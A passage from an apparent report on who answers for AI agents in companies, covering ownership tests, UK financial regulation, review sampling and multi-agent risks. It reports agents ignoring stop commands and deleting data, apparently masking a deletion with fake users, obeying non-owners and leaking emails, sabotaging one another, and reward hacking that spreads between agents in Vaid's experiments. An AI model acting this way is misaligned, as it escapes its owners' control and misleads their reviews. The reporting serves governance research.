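However, Ivanti describes the larger figure in two different ways. In its press release, Ivanti (2026) states that 85% of IT professionals reported having "AI policies or oversight mechanisms in place". A company can have an AI policy without naming an owner for each agent, so if the press release is correct, the 85% is not evidence about named owners. The 42% is the same in both documents, so the finding that accountability is often unclear is better supported. Both figures are self-reported, as Ivanti acknowledges, and neither shows whether owners could see or stop their agents.

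*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, April 2026) gives a better idea of what worries the people who govern agents. Elsayed and Jones interviewed ten practitioners and experts at large companies that were expanding their use of agents, and drew on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

The practitioners feared that agents would give themselves tasks indefinitely, with no clear human owner to hit the "kill switch". They worried even more about agents that could change records, because the harm might be impossible to undo. Some also doubted that the organisations deploying agents could keep a person overseeing each one.

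Another fear was that agents would inherit their creators' permissions, as Kiro reportedly did. One practitioner in healthcare said that if an employee with access to patients' health information builds an agent and shares it, a colleague without that access can get the information through the agent. The colleague might not realise this is a breach.

In the survey, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic safeguards that block agents from violating policies as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% rated audit trails the same way. These answers show what executives want, and ten interviews are too few to show how many agents lack an owner. But the practitioners were asking for much more than a named owner for each agent.

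### A test of real ownership

A company can test whether an agent's owner has more than a title by asking whether that person can see, stop, explain and change the agent. *Organizations face a major AI governance gap*, an article by the consultancy Okoone about Ivanti's survey, proposes the first three. The owner also needs to be able to change the agent, because otherwise they can only leave a faulty one running or stop using it. Other people can do the technical work, as long as they are required to do it when the owner asks.

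To test whether the finance director can see what the payment agent does, someone might ask them which bank accounts it changed the day before. The answer should distinguish the agent's changes from the clerks'. Most organisations in a survey covered in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's; 43% used shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity.

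For the stop test, the director could order a halt without warning and time how long new payments from the agent keep appearing in the payment system. Telling the agent to stop is not enough. Summer Yue, who leads safety work in Meta's AI division, was using an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw when it began deleting her emails against her instructions. It ignored her commands to stop, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), only 26% of organisations could revoke an agent's access within minutes, and 5% could not identify or stop rogue AI at all. Okta sells software for managing such access.

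Stopping the agent may not end the harm, as the Meta incident showed, so the director also needs to know who can undo what the agent did. For a fraudulent payment, the director needs the bank's emergency number and a clerk with the authority to call it.

An auditor could test whether the director can explain the agent's actions by picking a payment at random and asking the director why the agent made it. The explanation should rest on the kind of tamper-proof record that Bain recommends, because an agent's other actions may hide what it did. According to *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), the coding agent in the Replit incident reportedly also created about 4,000 fake users, which appear to have masked the deletion. Investigators in such a case have to rely on logs, backups and the state of the database.

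Some practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study preferred traces that show the agent's reasoning, because ordinary logs record only inputs and outputs. A trace could help the director find the email that misled the payment agent. But the trace is partly the agent's own account, so the director should check it against the supplier's file and the bank's records.

The director can test whether they can change the agent by asking IT to lower its payment limit from $20,000 to $10,000. A clerk then submits a test invoice for $12,000 to see whether the system holds it. If IT queues the request for the next quarter, the director does not really control the limit. Similarly, the engineers who used Kiro could have checked its plan but could not have changed AWS's rules on peer review.

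An owner who fails part of the test should not have to answer for that part until the company has fixed the problem, and the agent should do less in the meantime. For example, if nobody can give the finance director a reliable list of changed bank accounts, the payment agent should lose its permission to change them, and the clerks should make the changes instead.

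## Whether supervisors and senior managers can keep up

A finance director who can see, stop, explain and change the payment agent still makes none of its 400 daily decisions. UK financial regulators have long faced a similar problem, because managers of banks and insurers answer for thousands of decisions that their staff make without them. The regulators' rules would cover the invented company only if it were a financial firm, but their way of judging a manager could help any company that runs agents.

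### The Senior Managers Regime

Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm must make a named person responsible for each key area of its business. The firm applies to the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to approve that person. A Statement of Responsibilities sets out what they answer for, and they must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their area.

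A manager is not automatically at fault for a breach. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to stop a breach from occurring or continuing, or to keep the business under effective control. Under FCA guidance, "personal culpability" also matters, meaning whether the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances. By that test, the finance director would not be culpable just because the agent paid a fraudster, but might be culpable for letting the agent change bank accounts without a phone call.

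No senior manager has sole charge of AI under the regime. Addleshaw Goddard expects regulators to look first at the chief operations role, which normally covers technology. But the manager who runs insurance claims is responsible for how customers' claims turn out, even when an AI tool decides them. The firm doubts that this manager could avoid responsibility by blaming colleagues in IT or risk management. That supports the view that finance should answer for its own agent.

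Addleshaw Goddard also describes a hard case. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of unavoidable limits in the technology. The manager's firm adds imperfect safeguards. Customers who used to wait a month for an outcome now wait two days on average, and 95% of them get the same outcome they would have got without the tool. The tool causes serious harm to the other 5%. The lawyers see strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but accept that the point is arguable under the current rules.

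Approving the tool and keeping it running are separate decisions, though. If the tool handled 1,000 cases a week, it would fail about 50 customers in the first week, and the manager might fairly say that the pilot had given no sign of this. By the tenth week it would have failed about 500. The manager would then have to explain why nobody had noticed or, if somebody had, why the tool was still running.

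The House of Commons Treasury Committee heard evidence that some senior managers struggled to assess the harm AI tools might do to consumers because the tools were opaque. A manager who finds it hard to judge that risk in advance can still restrict what the tool decides and check how its decisions turn out.

### Five levels of autonomy

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published that July, sorts uses of AI into five levels by the role left to people. The examples in the table below come from consumer finance, and the last column gives the review's assessment of the Senior Managers Regime at each level.

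| Level | Human role | Example | How the regime copes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: uses AI as a tool | AI summarises a product's terms | Works well |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and acts with AI | AI compares savings products as the user refines the search | Works well |
| 3 | Consultant: guides AI and makes the decision | AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences | Works well, though people may need to challenge the AI's output |
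| 4 | Approver: authorises what AI has prepared | AI prepares a transfer for approval | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5 | Observer: monitors AI acting within set limits | AI carries out approved actions and logs them | Firms may struggle to show meaningful human control |

The payment agent works at the fifth level when it pays a routine invoice on its own, and at the fourth when the control plane holds a payment for a clerk to approve. One agent can work at several levels, so a company has to assess each kind of action.

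At the last two levels, Mills thinks the regulator may struggle to work out who was responsible in practice for what an AI system did. One cause is that people cannot easily see how a model reached its decision. Another is drift, in which a model tested at launch becomes less reliable as products, customers and fraud change.

The review nevertheless leaves the regime's structure alone. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, by Kirk, Toms and colleagues, confirms that the review recommends no new senior role for AI. No firm that responded wanted the accountability model changed, but firms did want clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. A head of AI would also have the same problem as CIOs, who already answer for work in departments that somebody else runs.

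Another reason Mills gives for keeping individuals accountable is that a firm racing to adopt AI might treat penalties as a cost of growing quickly. A senior manager who could personally face a sanction has more reason to object. This fits DeBardeleben's point that only the people around an AI system can be deterred, though the review includes no measurements of how much the regime changes their behaviour.

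Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) quotes a passage stating that individuals remain accountable even when parts of a model's behaviour are outside their direct control. Fraser and Suzor would presumably object, because they want accountability to come with both knowledge and control. The regime avoids much of this conflict if it holds managers accountable for taking the steps open to them. A finance director cannot control how a vendor retrains its model, but can insist that IT test each new version before the agent uses it.

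Most financial firms may not have reached the difficult levels yet. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), which reports these results, cautions that they describe the participating firms and not the whole sector.

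### What regulators have said since

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee called for practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA promised in March to share examples of good and poor practice, and published them in *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. The publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

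According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA expects senior managers to understand an AI system well enough to oversee it and challenge the people who run it, but not to be technical experts. They should also own the system's risks from the design stage. The FCA also suggests that firms negotiate with their vendors for a right to be told about model updates. With that right, the invented company could have retested the phone-call rule before a new version of the model reached the payment agent.

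National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms launched AI tools before deciding who would govern them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and the arrangements the firms added later left gaps in accountability.

*BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) complains that the examples explain little about what the FCA expects. Because they are illustrations, a manager who follows them cannot be certain of having taken reasonable steps. The regime may also become less detailed. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that a bill in the House of Lords in July 2026 would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements from the legislation.

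Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has focused more on what an institution should do. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on guidelines for managing AI risk, which would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. It proposed that boards and senior management oversee the risk, and that each institution keep an inventory of its AI and match its controls to the importance of each use. These proposals would give an examiner more to check than the British "reasonable steps" standard does, although the British approach makes it easier to identify who has to explain a failure.

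### Reviewing 400 invoices

Neither approach settles how much of an agent's work people should review. IMDA advises companies to require human approval before irreversible actions, such as making payments. If a clerk took three minutes to review each of the payment agent's 400 daily invoices, the reviews would take 20 hours a day. The company bought the agent to save clerks' time, but it would need two and a half full-time clerks to check the agent's work.

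IMDA also describes a looser arrangement in which a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. Reviewing only the largest 5% of invoices would mean checking 20 invoices, which would take one hour. That may not be enough if many of the errors are in smaller invoices.

Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of payments wrong, or two a day, and large invoices are no more likely to be wrong than small ones. The 380 payments that nobody reviews will then contain about 1.9 errors a day. The clerk reviewing the largest 20 will find an error about once every ten working days.

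Checking a random 40 of the other 380 payments would take two more hours and find about one error every five days. The figures in the table hold only if the clerk recognises every error.

| What a clerk reviews | Time per day | Errors found per day | Errors missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice | 20 hours | 2.0 | 0 |
| The largest 5% | 1 hour | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| The largest 5% and a random 40 of the rest | 3 hours | 0.3 | 1.7 |

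Reviewing the largest payments limits the damage a single mistake can do, which may justify the hour it takes even though it finds few errors. However, a fraudster who guesses the threshold for review can send invoices just below it.

The random check is more useful for measuring the agent's error rate than for catching individual errors. If a model update raised the rate to 2%, the check would find about four errors in a five-day week instead of one. The agent would have made about 40 errors by then, but the company would have good reason to stop it. A single week in which the check finds no errors proves little, because this happens in more than a third of weeks even at the normal error rate.

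To catch the fraud in the example, the company would do better to choose which payments to check according to their risk. If eight payments a day went to recently changed bank accounts and each phone call took ten minutes, clerks could confirm all eight by phone in 80 minutes. They would catch a false account whatever the size of the invoice.

### When reviewers stop looking

These figures depend on clerks paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily. At an error rate of 0.5%, a clerk sees on average 199 correct payments for every bad one and may come to expect the next one to be correct. If the clerk recognises only half the errors, the random check will find one every ten days, and the agent will look twice as reliable as it is.

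IMDA suggests two warning signs. One is that reviewers seldom reject or modify what the agent proposes (a low override rate), which may mean they are approving everything automatically. The other is that they respond very quickly, which may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much.

Neither sign proves that the review is poor. At the assumed error rate, a perfect reviewer of the 20 largest invoices would reject one every ten days, so careful review would produce a low override rate. A clerk who rejected one invoice in 20 would mostly delay good payments. Review time can also mislead, because an experienced clerk may need only 20 seconds when the screen shows that the invoice, order and delivery record agree, and another clerk might leave the screen open for three minutes while answering the phone.

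Reviews can also be short because too few people are doing them. If one clerk had to approve all 400 payments in an eight-hour day, each would get 72 seconds at most. Blaming that clerk for a missed fraud would make them a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Whoever set the workload should have to answer for it instead.

A company could test its reviewers more directly by putting false invoices into the queue, with payment blocked, and counting how many the clerks catch. If they missed 8 out of 20, the finance director would know that the approvals offered much less protection than one would assume from the records. The company could still use the two warning signs to decide which teams to test first.

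The design of approval requests also matters. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs, and a written reason from the reviewer when an action is especially risky. Its case study of Tencent, the Chinese technology company, describes a coding agent that can read files without permission but has to ask before modifying them or running commands. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language. If a command resembles one the engineer has already allowed but looks more dangerous, the system can ask again. This is a sensible way to ration engineers' attention, but Tencent gives no figures for how often they reject requests, so the case study doesn't show how well it works.

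### When output doubles

A company might also judge its reviewers by how often it later has to undo what they approved. Suppose a software firm tells its developers to double their output with AI. They propose twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later undoes does not rise.

That would be mildly reassuring, because if the extra changes had been much worse and reviewers had approved them anyway, the firm would probably have had to revert a larger share. But if the share stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of reverted changes doubles too. A team that used to make 1,000 changes and revert 20 would now make 2,000 and revert 40, and somebody would have to deal with the additional 20.

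The result also wouldn't show that reviewers had kept up. A firm reverts a change only after somebody finds a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. Developers may have repaired some faults with a further change instead, and they may not have found others yet. The AI-assisted code might also have been good enough to need little correction, in which case the reviewers' work mattered less.

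A developer can often restore the previous version of a program, but a bank may be unable to recover money from a fraudster. If the invented company judged its agent by the share of payments the company later tried to recover, it would miss any fraud that no supplier had yet complained about.

### Approving each action or setting limits

Approving each action lets a person stop a harmful one before it happens. This suits rare and drastic actions, such as deleting a live system, and Amazon introduced peer review for access to its production systems after the Kiro incident. For the 400 daily payments, it would be slow and expensive. In TechTarget's *Controlling AI models is harder than building them*, Gartner analyst Tori Paulman calls such an arrangement a "human approval factory". Paulman offers this as an opinion, without data, but the 20 hours of daily review support it in this case.

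The FCA is also wary of relying on a person in the loop. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk and can give a firm false comfort while the underlying fault remains. If clerks keep correcting the same mistake by the payment agent, the company should fix the agent. Kirk and colleagues advise firms to document what the reviewer is expected to do and when they can intervene, because just saying that someone is in the loop is unlikely to satisfy the regime.

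Requiring approval can also leave the blame with the clerk who clicked "approve", as Bain's rule could. If the company sets limits instead and something goes wrong, investigators should examine the choice of limits, which was made by someone who had time to think and could ask for advice.

Limits stop only the actions somebody thought of in advance. Monitoring can reveal the rest, but usually after some harm has occurred. It also helps only if someone acts on what it finds, so a company that replaced approvals with alerts nobody read would be worse off.

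A mixture of human approval and random checks makes most sense for the payment agent. The agent could pay without approval when the documents match, the amount is below $20,000 and the bank account has not recently changed. Clerks would approve larger payments, phone suppliers about new accounts and check 40 of the remaining payments at random each day. If no clerk were available, payments that needed approval would wait, as IMDA recommends when human supervisors are unreachable.

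The finance director would also have to decide how many errors should stop the agent. Suppose it pauses whenever the random check finds three in a week. If the true error rate rose from 0.5% to 2%, this rule would stop the agent within a week about three times in four. At the normal rate, it would cause a false alarm about once every 12 weeks. A threshold of four would cut false alarms to about one a year, but would catch the higher error rate within a week only a little more than half the time. Finance is better placed than IT to choose the threshold, because it knows what late payments and lost money cost.

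The company should also count the frauds it prevents. The FCA wants firms' incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If a clerk's phone call stopped a payment to a false account, no money would be missing, but the agent would still have treated a fraudulent email as genuine. Several such cases in a month would be a reason to take away the agent's power to change accounts.

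The agent may one day make a wrong payment of $900 that no clerk reviewed. The director could fairly be asked why the agent was allowed to make it alone, what the random checks had been finding and how quickly finance responded. The director would have a good answer if the limits were sensible and the checks had found about one error a week, but not if the checks had found six errors the week before and the agent was still running.

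## Whether agents that are each well managed are safe together

A company can set sensible limits for each of its agents, check their work and still miss what they do together. Suppose a company's marketing, facilities and HR departments each have an agent that can pay up to £5,000 without approval. The company also requires someone in finance to review any supplier due to receive more than £10,000 in a week. In one week, a training firm invoices each department for £4,800, and each agent finds a matching order and pays. All three agents stay within their limits, but together they pay the firm £14,400 without the finance review.

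The three orders may be genuine, or the firm may have billed for one course three times. If each department reviews a random tenth of its payments, there is about a 27% chance that a clerk will see at least one of the invoices, but it will look like an ordinary bill for £4,800. The chance that clerks review all three is one in a thousand, and even then a different person might review each one. The rule applies to the total, which none of the three owners is responsible for. Cutting every agent's limit to £2,500 would not help much, because the firm could send six invoices for £2,400 each.

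Permissions can combine in a similar way. Purchasing's agent might be allowed to add suppliers to a list, and finance's agent to pay any supplier on it. Dividing these jobs between two clerks helps prevent fraud because the second clerk may notice something odd. But according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as authorised. An email that tricks purchasing's agent into adding a fraudster to the list could then be enough to make finance's agent pay them.

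### Consistent decisions, unequal results

The combined result can break the law as well as a company rule. Three researchers at Santander's AI lab, giving their own views and not the bank's, argue that every agent at a lender could pass its checks while the lender discriminates against a group of customers. In the example that de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, use, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy. One group has long credit histories. The other has short ones, which lenders call thin files, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent makes a deduction for the uncertainty:

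score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

In the paper's simulation, caution starts at about 0.3. Uncertainty is 0.30 for applicants with long histories and 0.65 for those with thin files. Multiplying caution by uncertainty gives deductions of 0.09 and 0.195. If the cut-off for a loan were 0.5, an applicant with an estimate of 0.65 would get the loan with a long history (a score of 0.56) but not with a thin file (0.455). Every agent still passes its check, because the check tests only whether two applicants with the same score get the same decision, and they always do.

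The simulation has 200 of these decision-makers, which adjust their caution in response to the same signal about the lender's losses. Over 400 steps, the difference between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, on average across 20 runs. The researchers had set a limit of 5 points for the lender as a whole, but no individual check failed. In a second version, a monitor measured the difference across all 200 decision-makers and reduced the authority of some whenever the difference exceeded the limit, which held it at 5.2 points.

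These agents are formulas, not language models, and the monitor has exact figures that a real bank would have to estimate. The paper doesn't measure what the monitor's interventions would cost the bank. Its example also depends less on interaction between agents than the paper suggests. A single agent using this formula would approve fewer people with thin credit files on its own, and its owner could find this by comparing approval rates. The shared signal makes the problem worse by pushing all the agents in the same direction at once. Fair-lending law can look at a lender's overall pattern of decisions, so the bank could face legal trouble even if each owner had run every check the bank asked for.

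Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) tested groups of three language models in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. The groups discussed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a bank customer was a credit risk, usually until all three models agreed. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the decisions for men and for women. In one group, accuracy differed by 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points for each model working alone, but by more than 13 points when the models worked together. In another group, the difference was smaller when the models worked together than for any of them alone.

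Across 20 groups, discussion usually reduced the difference slightly, but it occasionally made bias up to ten times worse on some measures. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because the income test used 488 people and a change of two points could come from fewer than ten decisions. Still, nobody could have predicted a group's bias from its members' results, so a bank would have to test the group as a whole. If three departments each supplied one of the models, no department could do that test alone.

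### Agents that follow other people's instructions

An owner's checks also depend on the agent working for its owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents built on OpenClaw their own email accounts and file storage, along with access to shared chat channels. The agents could run commands on their own virtual machines and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

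The agents carried out most requests from people who did not own them, as long as the requests did not look obviously harmful. One researcher told an agent that he urgently needed to find some emails and asked for a list. The agent gave him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the text of nine emails unrelated to him, and its owner was not involved at any point.

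Agents also passed problems to one another. A researcher persuaded one agent to help write rules for a chat server and keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the rules, and later added special days on which the agent had to behave in certain ways. On one of those days, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible route to controlling that agent too.

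In another test, a researcher who owned neither of two agents told them to reply to each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is little computing, but neither agent had a reason to stop, and a task that needed more computing could have run for just as long.

Shapira and colleagues leave open who is responsible in such cases. The candidates include the person who made the request, the owner who failed to restrict access, the developers of the agent software and the company that trained the model. They argue that when one agent's action triggers another's, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that "resist clean attribution". At a minimum, they want whoever builds or deploys agents to state what human oversight exists, what it can realistically achieve and which failures it will miss.

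Inside one company, fewer parties could be responsible, since the same organisation employs both owners and chose to let their agents communicate. But if purchasing's agent forwards false bank details for a supplier and finance's agent pays, each owner could fairly blame an agent they do not control.

Agents can also cause trouble together by doing what their owners asked. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use, in which three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. They mistook one another's changes for deliberate interference and began to sabotage each other's work. With one of Anthropic's newer models, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with two older models, most runs either ended with one agent locking out the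 others or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents asked for a human to step in. That person would need the authority to choose among the three instructions, which no single agent's owner has.

### How cheating spreads

A company might hope to avoid these problems by testing each agent thoroughly before letting it work with others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, suggests that such a test can be badly misleading. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered them, which means fixing the design and the analysis in advance. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once for each round.)

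Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to recognise the test and return the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty test. Among agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work. Testing one of these agents alone would have given its owner little warning.

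Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. They could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had passed. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents said nothing, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty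 test, the share reached only 12%.

The 44% and 2% alone do not prove that neighbours caused the difference, because only the first cheater was planted. The smaller experiments are better evidence that they did, since they changed one feature of the record at a time. The size of the effect depends on the task and the model. On a second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When Vaid tried Claude Opus 5.5, it never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company whose departments choose their own models could therefore have some agents that copy bad practice and others that report it.

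Honest mistakes can also spread between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When asked to look it up, a second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

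### How closely this resembles a working company

The split payment is an invented example, but it is the most realistic of these cases because the agents do not need to communicate, only to pay the same supplier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which drew on talks with insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups, reports that in mid-2026 companies had many agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The agents were more likely to interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

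Software teams come closest to Vaid's experiments, since their coding agents read one another's work and automatic tests decide what gets accepted. But a real team would rarely give its agents only tasks whose tests honest work cannot pass. *Agents of Chaos* used working email accounts and real files, so it resembles a company that has given agents wide access and few controls. Its researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not try to measure how often they occur. The two lending studies are further from practice. One simulated a lender with formulas, and the other used standard datasets and models that are now at least a year old.

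This evidence shows that an owner's tests can miss harm that well-managed agents cause together, but not how often such harm occurs. These gaps in testing matter more as companies connect their agents.

### Naming someone for the combined result

After the split payment, an investigator might look for the agent that made the mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives three reasons why such a search can fail. The records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find among thousands of others even in complete records, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable. Better records help with the first two problems but not the third. The £14,400 split payment is an example of the third, because even a perfect log would show three agents each making a payment they were allowed to make.

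The framework's remedy is to decide in advance who answers for the result. An organisation can hold accountable whoever owns the system, approves its use or runs a particular control, so accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards. This is close to Thompson's proposal to put named people in charge of how an organisation is set up.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues assign the roles in more detail, using a RACI matrix and the three lines of risk management. The teams that run the agents supply the data on what they do together. Independent risk specialists are consulted, internal audit checks the arrangement, and the chief risk officer or the risk committee is accountable for whether the agents' combined behaviour stays within what the bank expects. Of the two, the officer is the better choice, because a committee gives the board nobody in particular to question.

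A company outside finance may have no chief risk officer, and one person is unlikely to understand every kind of combined result. It could name a different person for each:

| Combined result | Accountable | Power they need |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid to one supplier | Finance director | Hold a payment by any department's agent |
| Unequal treatment of similar customers | Head of customer service | Make other departments change their agents' rules |
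| Bad practice spreading between coding agents | Head of IT | Remove bad examples from shared records and retest the agents |
| Agents with conflicting instructions | Chief operating officer | Decide which instruction stands |

The last column matters as much as the second. A finance director who answers for the total but cannot put marketing's payment on hold would be another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they had little control over.

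### Whether sharing logs would be enough

Someone who dislikes central control could reply that the three departments only need to share their logs. Each owner would see what the others had paid, and they could agree among themselves what to do about it.

Some evidence supports this view. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents separately to move a file. One refused and the other complied. When their owner told them to check their emails, they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Without being told to discuss the requests, the first agent warned the second that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the second agreed to stop complying. Vaid's warnings worked in much the same way, without anyone in charge of the network.

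But agents can spread bad practice through the same channels. In Vaid's teams, agents learned to cheat from the shared record. If the departments share logs, the agents' owners should be able to read them, but the agents should not be able to treat another agent's past payments as examples to follow. Warnings also have to come early, because once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

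Checking a log at the end of the day would be too late to stop the split payment. The departments would do better to keep a running total for each supplier, which every agent must check before it pays. The first two payments would bring the training firm's total to £9,600. The third would take it past £10,000, so the system would hold that payment until somebody had looked at all three invoices. If the firm had billed for one course three times, the company would still have to recover one of the first two payments, but it would know about the overpayment.

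Three owners could set this up without a central team. With 40 agents, the owners would need 780 agreements to cover every pair, so they would need one set of rules for everybody instead. Sharing information would not settle disagreements. In the lending example, every owner might see that the bank was refusing too many people with thin files, but each might wait for another owner to make their agent less cautious, since the first to do so could take on more bad loans.

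The running total raises smaller versions of the same problem. Someone has to set the £10,000 threshold, notice when one supplier is using three names, and refuse when marketing asks for an exception for an urgent event. One of the three owners could do all this, but the other two would have to accept that person's decisions about their own agents.

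## What central control costs and where it fails

If marketing needs permission before its agent can pay for an urgent event, the event may be over before the answer comes. Departments that find the wait too long may stop asking for permission.

### Delay and workarounds

Suppose the invented company's central team can review five new agents a week, but departments propose eight. After ten weeks, 30 agents are waiting. A new proposal will then wait about six weeks for review, while the purchasing manager could build an agent on a personal login in an afternoon.

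Akira Bell, Mathematica's CIO, had this problem with governance in general. According to TechTarget, she told the MIT panel that people saw governance as "the obstacle", and that their ways around it "were the things that kept me up at night". Mathematica stopped using the word internally and adopted an "enablement" framework, which was intended to build trust and get people to work within the rules. Changing the name would not by itself shorten a six-week queue, and Bell gave no figures on whether the workarounds became rarer.

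BCG blames much of the delay on paperwork, review boards and manual sign-offs, and its ready-made templates are meant to make the compliant route the quickest. If six of the eight weekly proposals could use a template, the team would have only two new ones to review each week and could clear the backlog of 30 in ten weeks. Unusual agents would still have to wait for a reviewer, but the team could let low-risk ones start with limited permissions if it has not objected within five working days.

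Banning agents can also backfire. In a May 2026 version of *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, Microsoft warned that blocking agent identities might push teams to build agents under generic application accounts, which are harder to tell apart from other software. Microsoft omitted that warning from a September version for its cloud service in China, but still warned that some of its own products might fall back on accounts without agent-specific tracking. A company that bans agents could therefore end up with nearly as many and know less about them.

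### Agents the register misses

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that coding agents, desktop agents and home-made scripts now run on company laptops, often outside any inventory. It cites a 2025 global study in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their AI use. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many agents are unregistered, but they suggest that a company can't rely on staff to declare the agents they use.

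The paper also argues that agents speed up the growth of unapproved software because they can produce more of it. If each unapproved tool leads to two more before anyone finds it, one tool becomes 15 after three rounds. If the company removed more than half of the tools before they produced anything, their number would shrink. The paper calls detection necessary but not sufficient, since somebody still has to act on what it finds.

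Network monitoring can help find unregistered agents. Daily.Entra.News (2026) reports that a preview feature from Microsoft shows both managed and unregistered agents that reach the internet from a company's systems. It might miss an agent that uses a model stored on a laptop and works only with internal files. BCG also proposes blocking unregistered agents when they try to use a company system, but this works only if the system can recognise them.

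An agent is difficult to recognise when it acts for a person. Microsoft's Conditional Access lets administrators set rules for who or what may sign in. Entra Diff reports that rules aimed at agent identities do not cover agents acting on behalf of a signed-in user, because Microsoft's software applies the rules for that user instead. Microsoft offers a separate rule to block people from using agents in this way, but an agent that had the purchasing manager's password could escape both kinds of rule. The payment system's own block on unconfirmed accounts would still apply.

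Another gap is that many older agents run under ordinary application accounts, which Microsoft's new protections for agents don't cover, according to *Detecting AI agents and non-human identities in Microsoft Sentinel* (Graewer, 2026), a post on Microsoft's user forum. Microsoft's software does not send those accounts' sign-in records to a company's monitoring tools by default, so a security team could write an alert without noticing that it searches an empty table. In September 2026 Microsoft began automatically moving older agents built in Copilot Studio to the new system, according to Entra Diff, but that does not help with agents a company built elsewhere.

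A company may know even less about agents inside its vendors' products. It could stop staff from connecting these agents to its systems, but Microsoft says its setting for this also stops staff from approving ordinary applications. MSD's less drastic default restricts such agents to the products they came with. A company could also negotiate for the vendor's logs and for a way to stop the agent.

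### Gaps in the logs

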